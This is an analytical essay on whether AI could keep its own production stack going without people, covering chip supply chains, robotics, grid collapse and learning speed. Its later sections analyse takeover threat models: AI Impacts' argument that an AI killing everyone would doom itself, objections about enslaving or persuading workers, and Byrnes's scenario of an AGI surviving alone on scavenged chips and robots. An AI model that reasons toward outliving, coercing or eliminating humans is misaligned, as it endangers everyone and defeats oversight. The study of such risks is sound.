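Learning by trial and error can't go faster than the trials. Kevin Kelly, who helped found the magazine Wired, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. In *Thinkism*, published on The Technium, he responds to a scenario in which an AI works out how to design proteins within hours, orders some by email and has working nanotechnology two days later. Kelly thinks this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading everything already published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Somebody has to do the experiments, and greater intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Simulations can run faster, but people have to check them against real cells, which also takes time.

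The protein example has since come to support both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, and in a fraction of the time. Kelly's critics can fairly call that a triumph of computation, but the program had learned from well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out one by one over about half a century.

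Kelly's objection was about discoveries. It is weaker for an AI that only keeps existing factories running, since that would mostly mean repeating what people had already done. But it still applies, because an advanced chip spends roughly three months in the factory, and an engineer who changes an early step may have to wait that long to find out whether the finished chip works.

Chollet makes a broader objection in an essay that MIRI quotes at length. He argues that a mind is only one part of a larger system, which includes its body, surroundings and culture, and that the other parts limit what it can do. His evidence is that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over their circumstances. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design. The smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't show that people can't. This seems a good answer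 to the point about IQ, but slow experiments would still cause delays.

Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience. He denies that it must need a lot, and illustrates this with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. The rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance of heads as

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

Before any flips, the rule estimates the chance of heads at 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227 (about 67%). If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, a specialist who knows this from the start has an advantage, but the rule's estimate will probably be close after a dozen flips and very close after a couple of hundred. If somebody then swaps in a coin that lands heads only 7% of the time, the rule's estimate can adjust to that too, while the specialist's knowledge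 is useless.

In the chip factory, the specialist would be the experienced technician and the rule would be the AI. The comparison favours the AI as long as flips are quick, but if each flip took three months, two hundred would take 50 years.

Yudkowsky would say a superior mind needs far fewer observations than that. His story *That Alien Message* describes a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and the stars begin to flicker, sending about four million bits of data in a month and a half. The data are one frame of a film from another universe, and the next frame arrives ten years later. By the third frame, people have worked out a good deal of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third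 frame of a falling apple.

But a system could consider a theory without having reason to believe it. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* objects that Newton's theory also explains the apple and is much simpler to write down, and Yudkowsky allows that Newton's might be the leading hypothesis at that stage. Physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory because of observations that a webcam pointed at an apple could not supply, such as a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

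Yudkowsky also says that a single yes-or-no observation can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, which limits how quickly anyone can learn. Suppose a restarted factory produces chips that don't work, and exactly one of 1,024 equally likely causes is to blame. An engineer who corrects one possible cause in each three-month run will need about 500 runs on average, or more than 120 years. A perfect reasoner corrects half of the remaining possible causes in each run and uses the result to halve the list, so it finds the cause in ten runs, or two and a half years. With ten production lines, it could plan all ten tests in advance, run them at the same time and have the answer in three months.

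Real faults are messier than this example, and engineers measure chips during production instead of waiting for the end. Still, the example suggests that Yudkowsky and Kelly are each partly right. Better reasoning saves more than a century here, as Yudkowsky would expect. Kelly is right about the last two years, and shortening them takes more equipment.

Yudkowsky's favourite real example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go from scratch and surpassed all human players in three days. It played itself nearly five million times, which would take a person playing ten games a day over 1,300 years. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* raises the same objection about the number of games needed by AlphaZero, a later version, which it says learns no more from each game than a human brain does. Go is also simple enough for a computer to simulate perfectly, so practice takes few resources.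 Nobody can simulate a chip factory that well, especially the parts that nobody has written down.

The claim that AI systems learn no more from each experience than people do is harder to defend now that GPT-6 Astra has used fewer actions than the median person in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra had a vast amount of training, but so would a system trying to fix a broken factory. The result supports Cotra's second reply, although a wrong move in a factory could destroy a machine, which isn't a risk in these games.

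### Knowing how and being able to

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may become very capable. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they say that "intelligence" has become a slippery concept and should be split into capability and power. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and people's jobs to consist increasingly of directing AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan also distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it and spreading those products through the economy, and sees a big gap between models and useful products.

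If they are right, premise 1 could be true for decades while premise 3 stayed false, because nobody had given the AI control of the factories. But their view is partly a forecast about what people will choose to do, and competition might lead companies to give AI that control. Yudkowsky would add that a clever enough agent doesn't wait to be given control. He argues that intelligent agents look for ways round bottlenecks and often find them, and that this is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the Middle Ages.

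An AI might be able to do without chip factories, whereas Premise 2 assumes that it has to maintain roughly the industry we have now. In the conversation between Cotra and Lee, Cotra suggests that a superintelligent system might direct laboratory work until it had small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Like bacteria, these machines wouldn't need chip suppliers, so the tacit knowledge of the chip industry would no longer matter. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* calls nanotechnology mostly a pipe dream, because living cells are already close to the best machines of that size, and computers made from similar parts would be slow to train.

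The idea would be hard to rule out. An AI that replaced the present industry could ignore the great deal of unwritten know-how needed to keep it going. But keeping it going would take little new science, while replacing it would require discoveries about living matter, where experiments are slow and Kelly's objection is strongest.

### Explorers who starved where others lived well

In 1845 Sir John Franklin led a large, well-equipped British expedition to the Arctic in search of the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped it for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. In *Culture*, the anthropologist Robert Boyd points out that the Central Inuit had raised children in the same region for at least 700 years.

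Robert Burke and William Wills got into similar trouble in the Australian interior. They ran out of food on the way back from crossing the continent and became stranded at Cooper's Creek, where the local Yandruwandha people seemed to be thriving. The Yandruwandha gave them cakes made from a fern called nardoo, according to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*. Henrich (2016) notes in his lecture *The Secret of Our Success* that the explorers could not fish or hunt for themselves. They made their own nardoo flour without the full traditional preparation, and grew weaker although they ate plenty of it. The usual explanation is that badly prepared nardoo destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died in 1861. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived.

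These stories count against a simple version of premise 1. The explorers were as intelligent as the people around them, they had a strong motive to learn, and *The cultural evolution of technology* stresses that they had ample time. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that social learning is essential to explaining how people adapted to so many habitats, an achievement often credited to intelligence alone. Moderately clever people who try things and copy what works over many generations can develop methods that no genius could invent alone.

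Some of these methods are especially hard to rediscover because partial success looks like full success. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long soaking and toasting make it safe. A cook who leaves out a step may produce food that tastes fine but slowly poisons the people who eat it. In other cases, a near miss looks like a complete failure. Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016), in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, had people design virtual arrowheads for a simulated hunt. When designs close to the best one scored no better than poor ones, people working alone got no useful feedback, and copying others helped. A chipmaking process in which a dozen settings all have to be right probably presents the same problem.

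But unlike a stranded crew, an AI population would have libraries and instruments, and a simple chemical test can detect cyanide that a cook can't taste. It could also learn from people beforehand, as King did when he joined the Yandruwandha. His survival suggests that the explorers lacked information more than intelligence, which supports Cotra's plan to train AI while the experts are still available.

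The greatest difference is that the AI could run as many copies and share what each one learns with the rest. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, asked people and simple learning programs to produce virtual artefacts. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time, and they did best when their members could easily learn from each other. A million copies that exchange results within seconds would be in a far better position than Burke and Wills. Human trial and error took generations partly because each child had to start again, which the copies wouldn't have to do.

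Running many copies of an AI would not guarantee that they work well together. In the same experiment, the best groups were large but only partially connected, probably because members who all see everything soon settle on one idea and stop looking for others. The AI could keep its copies in separate teams, but they might still have too little variety, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Every copy of a given version of KataGo, for example, would fall for the same trick with a ring of stones. Yudkowsky doubts that human groups are a good guide to what AI copies could do together. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong players. The game shows how badly people can combine their efforts, though voting on one move at a time gave them little chance to divide the work.

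The explorers' failures are good evidence that one bright mind, or a small crew, can fail at something that ordinary people nearby do every day, but we can't infer much from them about a large population that keeps records, runs thousands of trials at once and forgets nothing.

### When "can solve" changes its meaning

Someone who asks whether an AI "can solve" the problem of a leaking pump may mean whether it can give the correct procedure, whether it could learn to do the repair given a robot, some spare pumps and a few weeks, or whether it could stop the leak tonight.

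Exams, benchmarks and proofs mostly show that a system can give correct answers, but the production stack needs somebody who can do practical work, such as stopping a leak. An argument that uses "competent" in the first sense in premise 1 and the second sense in premise 2 seems valid but isn't. Premise 3 appears to close the gap by giving the AI a body, but skill takes more than a correct procedure and good hands, which is why people can follow a video on plastering and still plaster badly.

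If "can solve" means "can do it now" throughout, the argument is valid but not very useful. To establish premise 1, somebody would have to watch the AI do nearly every job in the stack, and that would almost establish the conclusion without the argument.

The best version uses the middle meaning and includes what learning requires:

1. Given equipment to practise on and enough time, the system could learn to do everything that people together do to keep the production stack going.
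2. It would have the bodies, materials and access for both the practice and the work.
3. It would finish learning, and be able to do all the necessary work at once, before breakdowns stopped it.

If all three premises are true, the system could sustain itself. High general competence is good evidence for the first, particularly if the system has shown that it learns quickly from real equipment. It also makes the other two more likely, because a system that needs ten trials instead of 500 uses up fewer machines and less time. But competence alone can't establish them, because they also depend on how many robots and spare parts the system starts with.

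## What people still do to keep AI running

Companies publish a good deal about who does the physical work behind AI, so readers can check how close machines are to having the bodies, materials and access they would need to be self-sufficient. Most of that work lies along the path of an AI chip from quartz mine to data centre. Globaia's *AI Chain*, an interactive map of AI production, marks about 400 locations along that path, including mines, chip factories and offices.

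### From quartz to wafers

The silicon in a chip comes from fairly ordinary quartz. Furnaces heat the quartz with carbon to produce raw silicon, and chemical plants turn that into a gas, purify it and turn it back into a solid. A wafer maker then melts the solid in a crucible, slowly pulls out a single crystal and saws it into thin discs called wafers. The machines run mostly by themselves, but people load them, change the crucibles and repair the pumps.

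The rarer, high-purity quartz that Cotra mentions goes mainly into the crucibles, because an impure crucible would contaminate the silicon. Much of it comes from Spruce Pine, a small district in North Carolina. The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous website, puts the district's share at 70 to 90% of the world's supply, which is close to press estimates but hard to verify. Hurricane Helene stopped production there in September 2024, and crews had to restore roads, railway lines and electricity before deliveries could return to normal.

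Some large mines already need few drivers. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs driverless trucks and trains that its staff supervise from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. People at the mines still service the trucks, handle explosives and replace worn parts.

### Inside the chip factory

At TSMC, robots pick up the boxes of raw wafers and driverless vehicles take them from the loading dock to the factory. TSMC's *An Admired Employer* reports that warehouse staff moved 95% less weight by hand because of this system, which the company introduced in 2020. Machines also unpack the wafers for the cleanroom in 16 steps, which eliminates about 13 million manual tasks a year, according to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*.

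From then on, the wafers travel between machines on overhead rails. Software chooses which machine each batch goes to next, inspects wafers for defects and looks for signs that equipment is about to fail.

Despite this automation, TSMC's workforce grew 8% in 2025, to 90,557. The number of technicians rose by only 2%, to 24,917, while the number of "professionals", presumably mostly engineers, rose by 10%, to 44,690. Automation may well explain why a fast-growing company needed so few extra technicians. But some of the engineers are developing future chips, so the total overstates how many people an AI would need just to make more of today's chips.

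In his conversation with Cotra, Lee guessed that chip factories had already automated most of their routine tasks and kept people mainly because machines sometimes need fixing, including at night. An executive at Amkor, a chip-packaging company, similarly says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Smart Manufacturing Makes Gains In Chip Industry* that "lights-out" factories, which can run with nobody on the production floor, may still have people overseeing the control systems and maintaining the equipment. An empty floor is therefore weak evidence that a factory could do without people.

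TSMC employees also registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, so an AI with access to the company's records would start with much more than the textbooks in Lee's example of a factory. It would still lack whatever nobody recorded, and TSMC's training plan relies on experience for 70% of what employees learn. The company is also using smart wearables to help remote teams work together, a modest version of Cotra's idea of workers with cameras and earpieces, with people instead of an AI giving the advice.

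### The machines that print chips

Lithography machines print the patterns on a chip by shining light through or off a patterned plate onto the wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the kind that the most advanced chips require. In these machines, a laser hits tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and mirrors direct the resulting ultraviolet light. One current model can process 230 wafers an hour without anyone having to touch them, up from 160 for its predecessor.

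People make, install and repair chipmaking machines. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists the equivalent of more than 44,000 full-time employees, 5,100 suppliers and sales of 535 machines. That is about 82 employees for every machine sold that year, not counting the suppliers' staff. Some suppliers, such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, which makes the lasers, are as hard to replace as ASML itself.

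ASML plans to cut about 1,700 jobs, or 4% of its staff, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *ASML Delivers Record 2025 Profit as AI Driven Chip Demand Accelerates*. The company says it is making the cuts to streamline its operations, so they are little evidence that machines are taking over the work.

ASML reuses 90% of the parts that come back from customers and its own factory. An AI population could reduce its need for new parts in the same way, but it would have to collect, test and refurbish the used ones.

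### Packaging, electricity and construction

A finished wafer goes to a packaging plant, where machines cut it up and join each AI processor to stacks of memory chips. Packaging used to involve more manual work than wafer production, but TSMC has automated much of it. One plant that opened in 2023 has more than 32 kilometres of automated transport, according to AIwire (2023). Other factories then build the packaged chips into servers, which involves plugging in many cables and hoses.

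Making the chips takes a great deal of electricity. TSMC alone uses nearly 10% of Taiwan's supply, Focus Taiwan reported in June 2026. Software balances supply and demand on a modern grid from second to second, but people maintain the power stations and lines. A gas-fired station may need a few dozen staff, while a nuclear plant needs 500 to 800, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, an American trade group.

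Construction is probably the least automated step. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* lists the electricians, pipefitters, welders and other workers needed to wire and cool data centres, and treats the shortage of them as a limit on AI's growth, alongside chips and power. The main American electricians' union wants to bring more than 100,000 people into the trade.

Running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that about 1,500 people were building OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which would have about 100 permanent jobs. Since a building can last for decades, a shortage of builders would stop an AI population from growing long before it stopped the existing systems from running.

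### Repairs and the working life of AI chips

Those 100 people matter because AI chips fail fairly often. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and 220 of them involved faults in the processors or their memory. Software restarted the training nearly every time, and people had to step in significantly only three times, but software can't physically replace a dead chip.

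If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the failure rate would have been about 9% a year. The true rate was presumably lower, because some chips work again after a reset. At 9%, a data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about 25 a day.

AI Impacts puts the lifetime of an AI chip at about five to seven years. Companies use similar periods in their accounts. In 2025 Alphabet and Microsoft spread the cost of servers over six years and Meta over five and a half, while Amazon had cut the period for some equipment from six years to five. But these periods partly reflect when a company expects newer chips to make its old ones uneconomic, so they are a poor guide to when chips physically wear out. An AI population with no new chips would keep the old ones running for as long as they worked.

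### A rough count of the people

Cotra and Lee both guess that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, but neither has counted them. Globaia's map counts places rather than people, and each company report covers only one company. A rough estimate can start from the number of people in each industry and the share of their work that serves AI.

| Industry | People in the industry | Share serving AI | People serving AI |
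|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking | 2 million | 25% | 500,000 |
| Equipment and materials for chipmaking | 1 million | 25% | 250,000 |
| Data centres | 2.3 million | 25% | 575,000 |
| Electricity | 20 million | 1% | 200,000 |
| Mining | 21 million | 1% | 210,000 |
| Building AI data centres | 250,000 | 100% | 250,000 |
| Total | about 47 million | | about 2 million |

Four of the industry figures come from published estimates, some of them old: Deloitte's for chipmaking in 2021, the Uptime Institute's forecast for data centres in 2025, and the International Energy Agency's for electricity and the International Labour Organization's for mining, both for 2019. The percentages and the figures for equipment and construction are all guesses. The 1% for electricity is probably too high, since the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of every kind used about 1.5% of the world's electricity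 in 2024.

The total of two million measures how much labour AI uses. AI might need more people than that to survive, because nobody can run 1% of a copper mine or power line. Keeping all six industries running in full would take 47 million people. That figure includes workers at mines and power stations that could close if AI were their only customer, but it leaves out shipping, steel, chemicals and everyone who grows the workers' food. If each worker relied on four other people for such things, the total would be more than 230 million.

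Cotra's guess of tens of millions is therefore reasonable, but so is a figure several times higher or lower. The uncertainty comes more from not knowing how much of the economy could shut down before the chips stopped than from missing statistics.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much human work OpenAI's computers could do. It divides the amount of text they could produce by the amount GPT-5 needs for tasks that would fill a person's working day. This gives between 2.4 million and 24 million digital workers, depending on the task, and combining it with another method gives a median of 7 million. If that is roughly right, one company's AI could already do more hours of software work than all the people in the table's last column work for AI, but it could not do physical tasks such as carrying a spare part across a room.

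### What humanoid robots do in paid work

The obvious way to give AI bodies is to build robots shaped like people, because people designed factories, ladders and door handles for themselves. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025, more than 5,000 of them by the Chinese company AgiBot, while another firm, IDC, counted about 18,000. TrendForce forecast that more than 50,000 would ship in 2026. By comparison, the International Federation of Robotics counted nearly 4.7 million ordinary industrial robots at work in 2024, most of them arms fixed in one place.

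Many humanoid robots go to laboratories, shows and companies that want to collect training data, but a few have done factory or warehouse work. Robots from the American company Figure worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months in 2025. They lifted sheet-metal parts out of bins and placed them on a fixture for welding. Figure reported that they loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. In a warehouse in Georgia, Agility Robotics' Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic boxes by November 2025.

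These robots did useful work, but each repeated one task in a place that people had arranged for it. According to Figure, the forearm failed more often than any other part. Engineers had to fit a lot of motors and wiring into it without letting it overheat.

Few robot makers publish the average time between failures. Lee writes that a prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body works for decades. Short battery life is easier to deal with than frequent repairs, and in 2025 the Chinese company UBTech demonstrated a humanoid robot that changes its own battery.

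An AI population could survive frequent breakdowns if it could supply enough spare parts. Suppose a million robots each work 140 hours a week and break down once a week, and each repair takes another robot five hours. Repairs then use less than 4% of the robots' time. But if each breakdown also uses up a motor, the robots need 52 million new motors a year, compared with one million if they each broke down once a year. Poor reliability is mainly a problem because supplying so many parts takes factories, metals and transport.

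### Moravec's paradox and the sense of touch

Moravec's paradox would explain why AI can prove theorems while robots still do simple work like moving boxes. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests but not a one-year-old at seeing and moving. His explanation was that our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to evolve sight, balance and grasping, so these skills feel effortless even though they are extremely complicated. Abstract reasoning evolved so recently that we are still bad at it, which makes it easier for a machine to match us.

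A second explanation is that people have written down a vast amount of reasoning, which AI can learn from, but have hardly recorded what their hands feel. Companies can collect that missing data, but if hand skills are hard because evolution refined them for so long, they may remain hard for machines.

Moravec's paradox describes some striking cases from the 1980s, but it isn't a general law and can't predict which skill machines will learn next. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, but people rarely mention them because they aren't surprising.

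Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that robots will become dexterous by watching videos of people at work, because data about touch is missing. In a September 2025 essay, he notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. He describes an experiment in which a woman picks up and lights a match within seconds, then takes about four times as long with numb fingertips, although her eyes, muscles and brain are unchanged. He argues that AI learned speech and images so well partly because engineers had spent decades working out how to record them, which they have not done for touch.

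Collier told Cotra and Lee that others have replied to Brooks by comparing robot hands to self-driving cars. The cars don't have human eyes, but they supplement their cameras with lidar and radar. A robot hand could likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared or other senses that people lack.

Surgery supports that reply. For about two decades, surgeons stitched tissue with remote-controlled robots that gave them almost no sense of touch. They learned to judge force by watching how the tissue moved. A good enough mind can evidently compensate for a missing sense, at least with special instruments and long training. But the surgeons could see the tissue, so this doesn't prove that a robot could find a loose screw hidden behind a pump.

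Recent results also count against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. In November 2025, the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that one of its robots had made espresso for 13 hours and another had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The robots had improved by practising and by learning from corrections. In January 2026, Figure showed a humanoid with sensitive fingertips taking a single pill out of a box. Companies choose which demonstrations to publish, so these don't show how often the robots fail. Making espresso on a familiar machine is also much easier than passing the coffee test in a stranger's kitchen. But robots are learning some delicate skills, and they are starting to collect the touch data that Brooks said was missing.

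Brooks also warns that a large walking robot can lose its balance and fall on someone, so he advises people to keep their distance. This is a serious obstacle to using humanoids in today's factories, but it would matter less in a world without people, where a falling robot could damage only machines.

### Whether bodies or software hold robots back

Cotra thinks poor control software limits robots more than their bodies do, and she believes the same was true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make thousands of existing humanoid robots useful quite quickly. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either. He says dancing is fairly easy for a robot because it is "just physics", but that picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force.

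Having a skilled person control a robot remotely can show whether its body or its software is the limit. If the person can do the job, the body is good enough and the software needs to improve. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University remotely controlled a fairly cheap two-armed robot to cook and clean, though it worked slowly. That supports Cotra's view for kitchen work. Reconnecting an optical cable in a crowded rack is a harder test, because the robot's fingers may block its view and a slight push in the wrong direction can damage the connector.

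Lee's case is strongest on durability, which remote control does not test. A scratched robot hand does not heal as a cut finger does. He compares building an artificial body with building an artificial bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near making one that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Lee thinks some abilities of the human body might require a technology quite unlike steel and plastic.

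He also argues, more optimistically, that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most jobs if people redesigned the world's equipment with bigger knobs. A data-centre owner could do that fairly easily by ordering racks with connectors that robots can grip. It would be much harder for the thousands of small suppliers whose machines are decades old.

Cotra admits that she would like to know more about robotic hands, and asks whether anybody could build an excellent one for $100 million. If so, the problem is cost, which tends to fall as production rises. If not, Lee is right that the body is a separate limit.

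### The last 1% of a job

Even good humanoids may not replace people soon, because they compete with simpler robots. Lee points out that a machine fixed to a factory floor is often cheaper, tougher and easier to repair, and can do 90% of a task if a person brings it a box of parts, so a company that wants to save money will buy the simple robot and keep the person. He expects this to continue until machines do 95 to 99% of the work, with people doing the rest.

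The last 1% of the work can require far more than 1% of the staff. Suppose 200 people work at a chemical plant and robots take over 99% of their hours. The remaining hours equal two full-time jobs. But if the plant must always have an electrician, a pipefitter and a chemist on hand, and it takes about four people to cover each post around the clock, the plant still needs 12 people.

AI could reduce that number without better robots. If it knew all three trades and could talk an ordinary worker through any repair, the plant would need only one person at a time instead of three, for a total staff of four. Getting from four to none is harder, because a robot would have to handle every remaining task, including those that come up once in ten years. Lee recalls that Waymo's driving software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict when it would reach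 99.99%.

Cotra would count it as progress if specialised robots took over more of the remaining work, while Lee would watch humanoids. If robotics advances rapidly but companies still buy very few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that the work people still do will be hard for AI to take over.

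## What would happen to AI if everyone vanished

The easiest way to see how much that last 1% of the work matters is to imagine that the people who do it, and everyone else on earth, vanish at noon tomorrow, leaving every machine intact and every warehouse full. Cotra and Buterin both use this hypothetical in their definitions. The hypothetical also adds a deadline to the argument from competence, because the AI has to learn and do the essential work before its equipment fails.

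### From the power grid to the chips

The electricity grid would probably fail first. It stores very little energy, so supply has to match demand from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below normal, which is 60 hertz in North America. If it stays too low, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how this began to happen in Texas in February 2021, when a winter storm raised demand and disabled power stations. Even with a full staff on duty, the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz before operators could cut off enough customers. Federal investigators later found that many more generators would have disconnected if the frequency had stayed that low for another five minutes.

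Two of the clearest public estimates of how long the grid would last without people come from articles about zombies. The more detailed estimate is in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* by Una, who had spent many months in power-station control rooms and also asked other specialists.

| Power station | Might run unattended for | What would probably stop it |
|---|---|---|
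| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Lack of fuel, or an alarm that nobody answers |
| Gas | 1 to 3 days | Falling pressure in the pipeline |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | Something that requires an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

Coal stations would do worst without people because bulldozers have to push coal onto a conveyor and operators have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Simple gas turbines need much less attention. Una worked at a station where the turbines ran for three days at a time while the operators read and made fishing flies.

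The grid would fail sooner than its best power stations because failures spread. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 North American power stations shut down within a few hours, even though people were working to stop it. Una guesses that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours of everyone vanishing. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also predicts that fossil-fuel stations would shut down within a day and bring down the rest.

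These are informed guesses, and they are old. Una assumed that coal supplied about half of American electricity, but it now supplies less than a fifth. Today's grid might last a few days longer, though the gas pipelines would still lose pressure.

Data centres have backup generators, but those need fuel and maintenance. National Geographic puts the failure rate of emergency diesel generators at 40% and expects most to last no more than one or two days without an operator. A data centre's generators are probably in better condition than average, but nobody would refill their tanks. Cooling would fail too, since it needs electricity and sometimes mains water, which loses pressure in a long blackout. Overheated chips slow down and then shut down. Within days or weeks, most of the world's AI would have stopped, although nearly all of its chips would still work.

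An AI that already controlled the power stations could keep the power on for longer. Una also considers a slower disaster, in which operators have time to split the grid into independent islands and ignore minor alarms. Nuclear stations might then run for a year or more before they needed refuelling. Coal stations keep enough coal for 45 to 60 days, which could last six months or more at reduced output. Software could make many of the same decisions as the operators, but it would also need a way to drive the bulldozers that move the coal.

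If the AI solved that problem, it would next run short of pumps, fans and other spare parts, and eventually of chips. Many chips would probably last longer than the five to seven years that AI Impacts estimates.

### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

AI Impacts uses this dependence to question a well-known warning by Yudkowsky. He wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that an AI could make people lose without winning itself. If everyone died in a world like today's, the AI would lose its power stations, chip factories and the people who run them, so it would probably doom itself as well.

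The piece answers four objections. Two are that the AI could learn to replace people, with or without practice. AI Impacts again replies that the AI would need to practise and that people would probably notice. A third objection is that the AI could enslave or persuade the workers it needs. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because the AI would need the cooperation of particular experts all over the world, and couldn't pick whoever was easiest to persuade.

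The last objection is that the AI might not try to survive. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to seize power and kill everyone. That answer holds for many goals, but some long-term goals don't require the AI to survive. If a system's only goal were to keep future carbon emissions as low as possible, it could achieve that by killing everyone, and it would then have no reason to keep itself running.

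Readers made other objections in the comments on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a second copy of the piece (TAI stands for transformative AI). One argued that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant must already have secured its independence, but destroying something can take far less skill than replacing it. The same reader made a better point, that a good planner would see the problem and avoid such an obvious mistake. AI Impacts could agree, because it argues only that a careful AI would not kill everyone too early.

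An AI's dependence on people protects them only if the AI understands that dependence and acts accordingly. A careless AI might destroy humanity anyway. Another reader imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which somebody told an AI agent to destroy humanity. The successor plays the villain without thinking ahead and does enormous damage. Later it needs maintenance and tries to contact the right people, but they are gone.

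### One chip, one solar panel and two robots

In *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes predicts that almost as soon as AGI exists, some AGI will be able to survive indefinitely without people, so even a careful AI would not have to wait long. By AGI he means a system that could, for example, found a company and build it into a large business with no human help. He doesn't think language models will ever become AGI. He expects it to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like a brain does, and he guesses that one such AI would need only about as much computing power as a single gaming chip provides.

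In an exchange of comments with a sceptical reader, Byrnes explained how an AI might survive. In his scenario, everyone on earth has suddenly died, and one AI as clever as John von Neumann is running on a chip connected to a solar panel. It controls two robots, which can start another copy of the AI whenever they find another chip and panel. They can also build more robots from salvaged parts. Ordinary houses contain chips, and data centres contain a great many more. Solar panels can work for 30 years, and if one robot breaks, another can repair it.

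This is close to von Neumann's design for a machine that builds copies of itself from a large supply of spare parts, except that here the parts come from an abandoned civilisation. It also removes AI Impacts' assumption that the AI has to keep the present economy going, because the AI can use what people left behind while it learns to make replacements.

The sceptical reader answered that power generators would break down within weeks or months, and that the chips would have no electricity after two weeks at most. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. He admitted that many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but thought a resourceful electrical engineer could solve that problem. The reader then accepted that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

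So the grid is a good objection to data centres surviving but a poor one to Byrnes's scenario, in which one mind needs only a single gaming chip. The panels on an ordinary house average roughly a kilowatt over the year, enough for two gaming computers if batteries cover the night. A server with eight data-centre chips can draw about ten kilowatts, which would take a still manageable ten houses. But an AI that needed 100,000 such chips working together would need more than 100,000 connected roofs, making it nearly as dependent on a grid as AI is now. Byrnes's figure of one gaming chip is a guess about a kind of AI that nobody has built, and he says it rests largely on his opinions about how the brain computes.

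In a separate discussion, another reader argued that a single robot and its panels would wear out long before it could make new chips. Byrnes agreed that one robot wouldn't achieve much alone, but said it might build a second from old car parts, and the two could then build a third and fourth. The reader suspected that each generation would be less reliable and less precise than the last, and that the work would also wear out the original robot.

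### When a robot population grows

This disagreement is about whether a robot can build enough others before it wears out. A population of robots grows only if each one builds, on average, more than one working successor:

R = L × f / b

R is the average number of successors per robot. L is a robot's working life in hours, and f is the share of that time it spends building new robots rather than on other work, such as repairs and looking after power supplies. The number of robot-hours needed to produce one working robot, including the search for parts and failed attempts, is b.

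Nobody has measured these quantities for robots made from scrap, so the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose robots spend half their time building new robots (f = 0.5), and each new robot takes 1,500 robot-hours.

| Working life | Successors per robot (R) | 1,000 robots after ten generations |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 0.67 | about 17 |
| 3,000 hours | 1 | 1,000 |
| 6,000 hours | 2 | about 1 million |

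The robot population dies out if each robot lasts 2,000 hours but grows rapidly if each lasts 6,000. Intelligence alone doesn't determine which happens, but it can affect all three terms. A smarter AI might design robots that take less work to build, waste fewer parts, or schedule repairs better.

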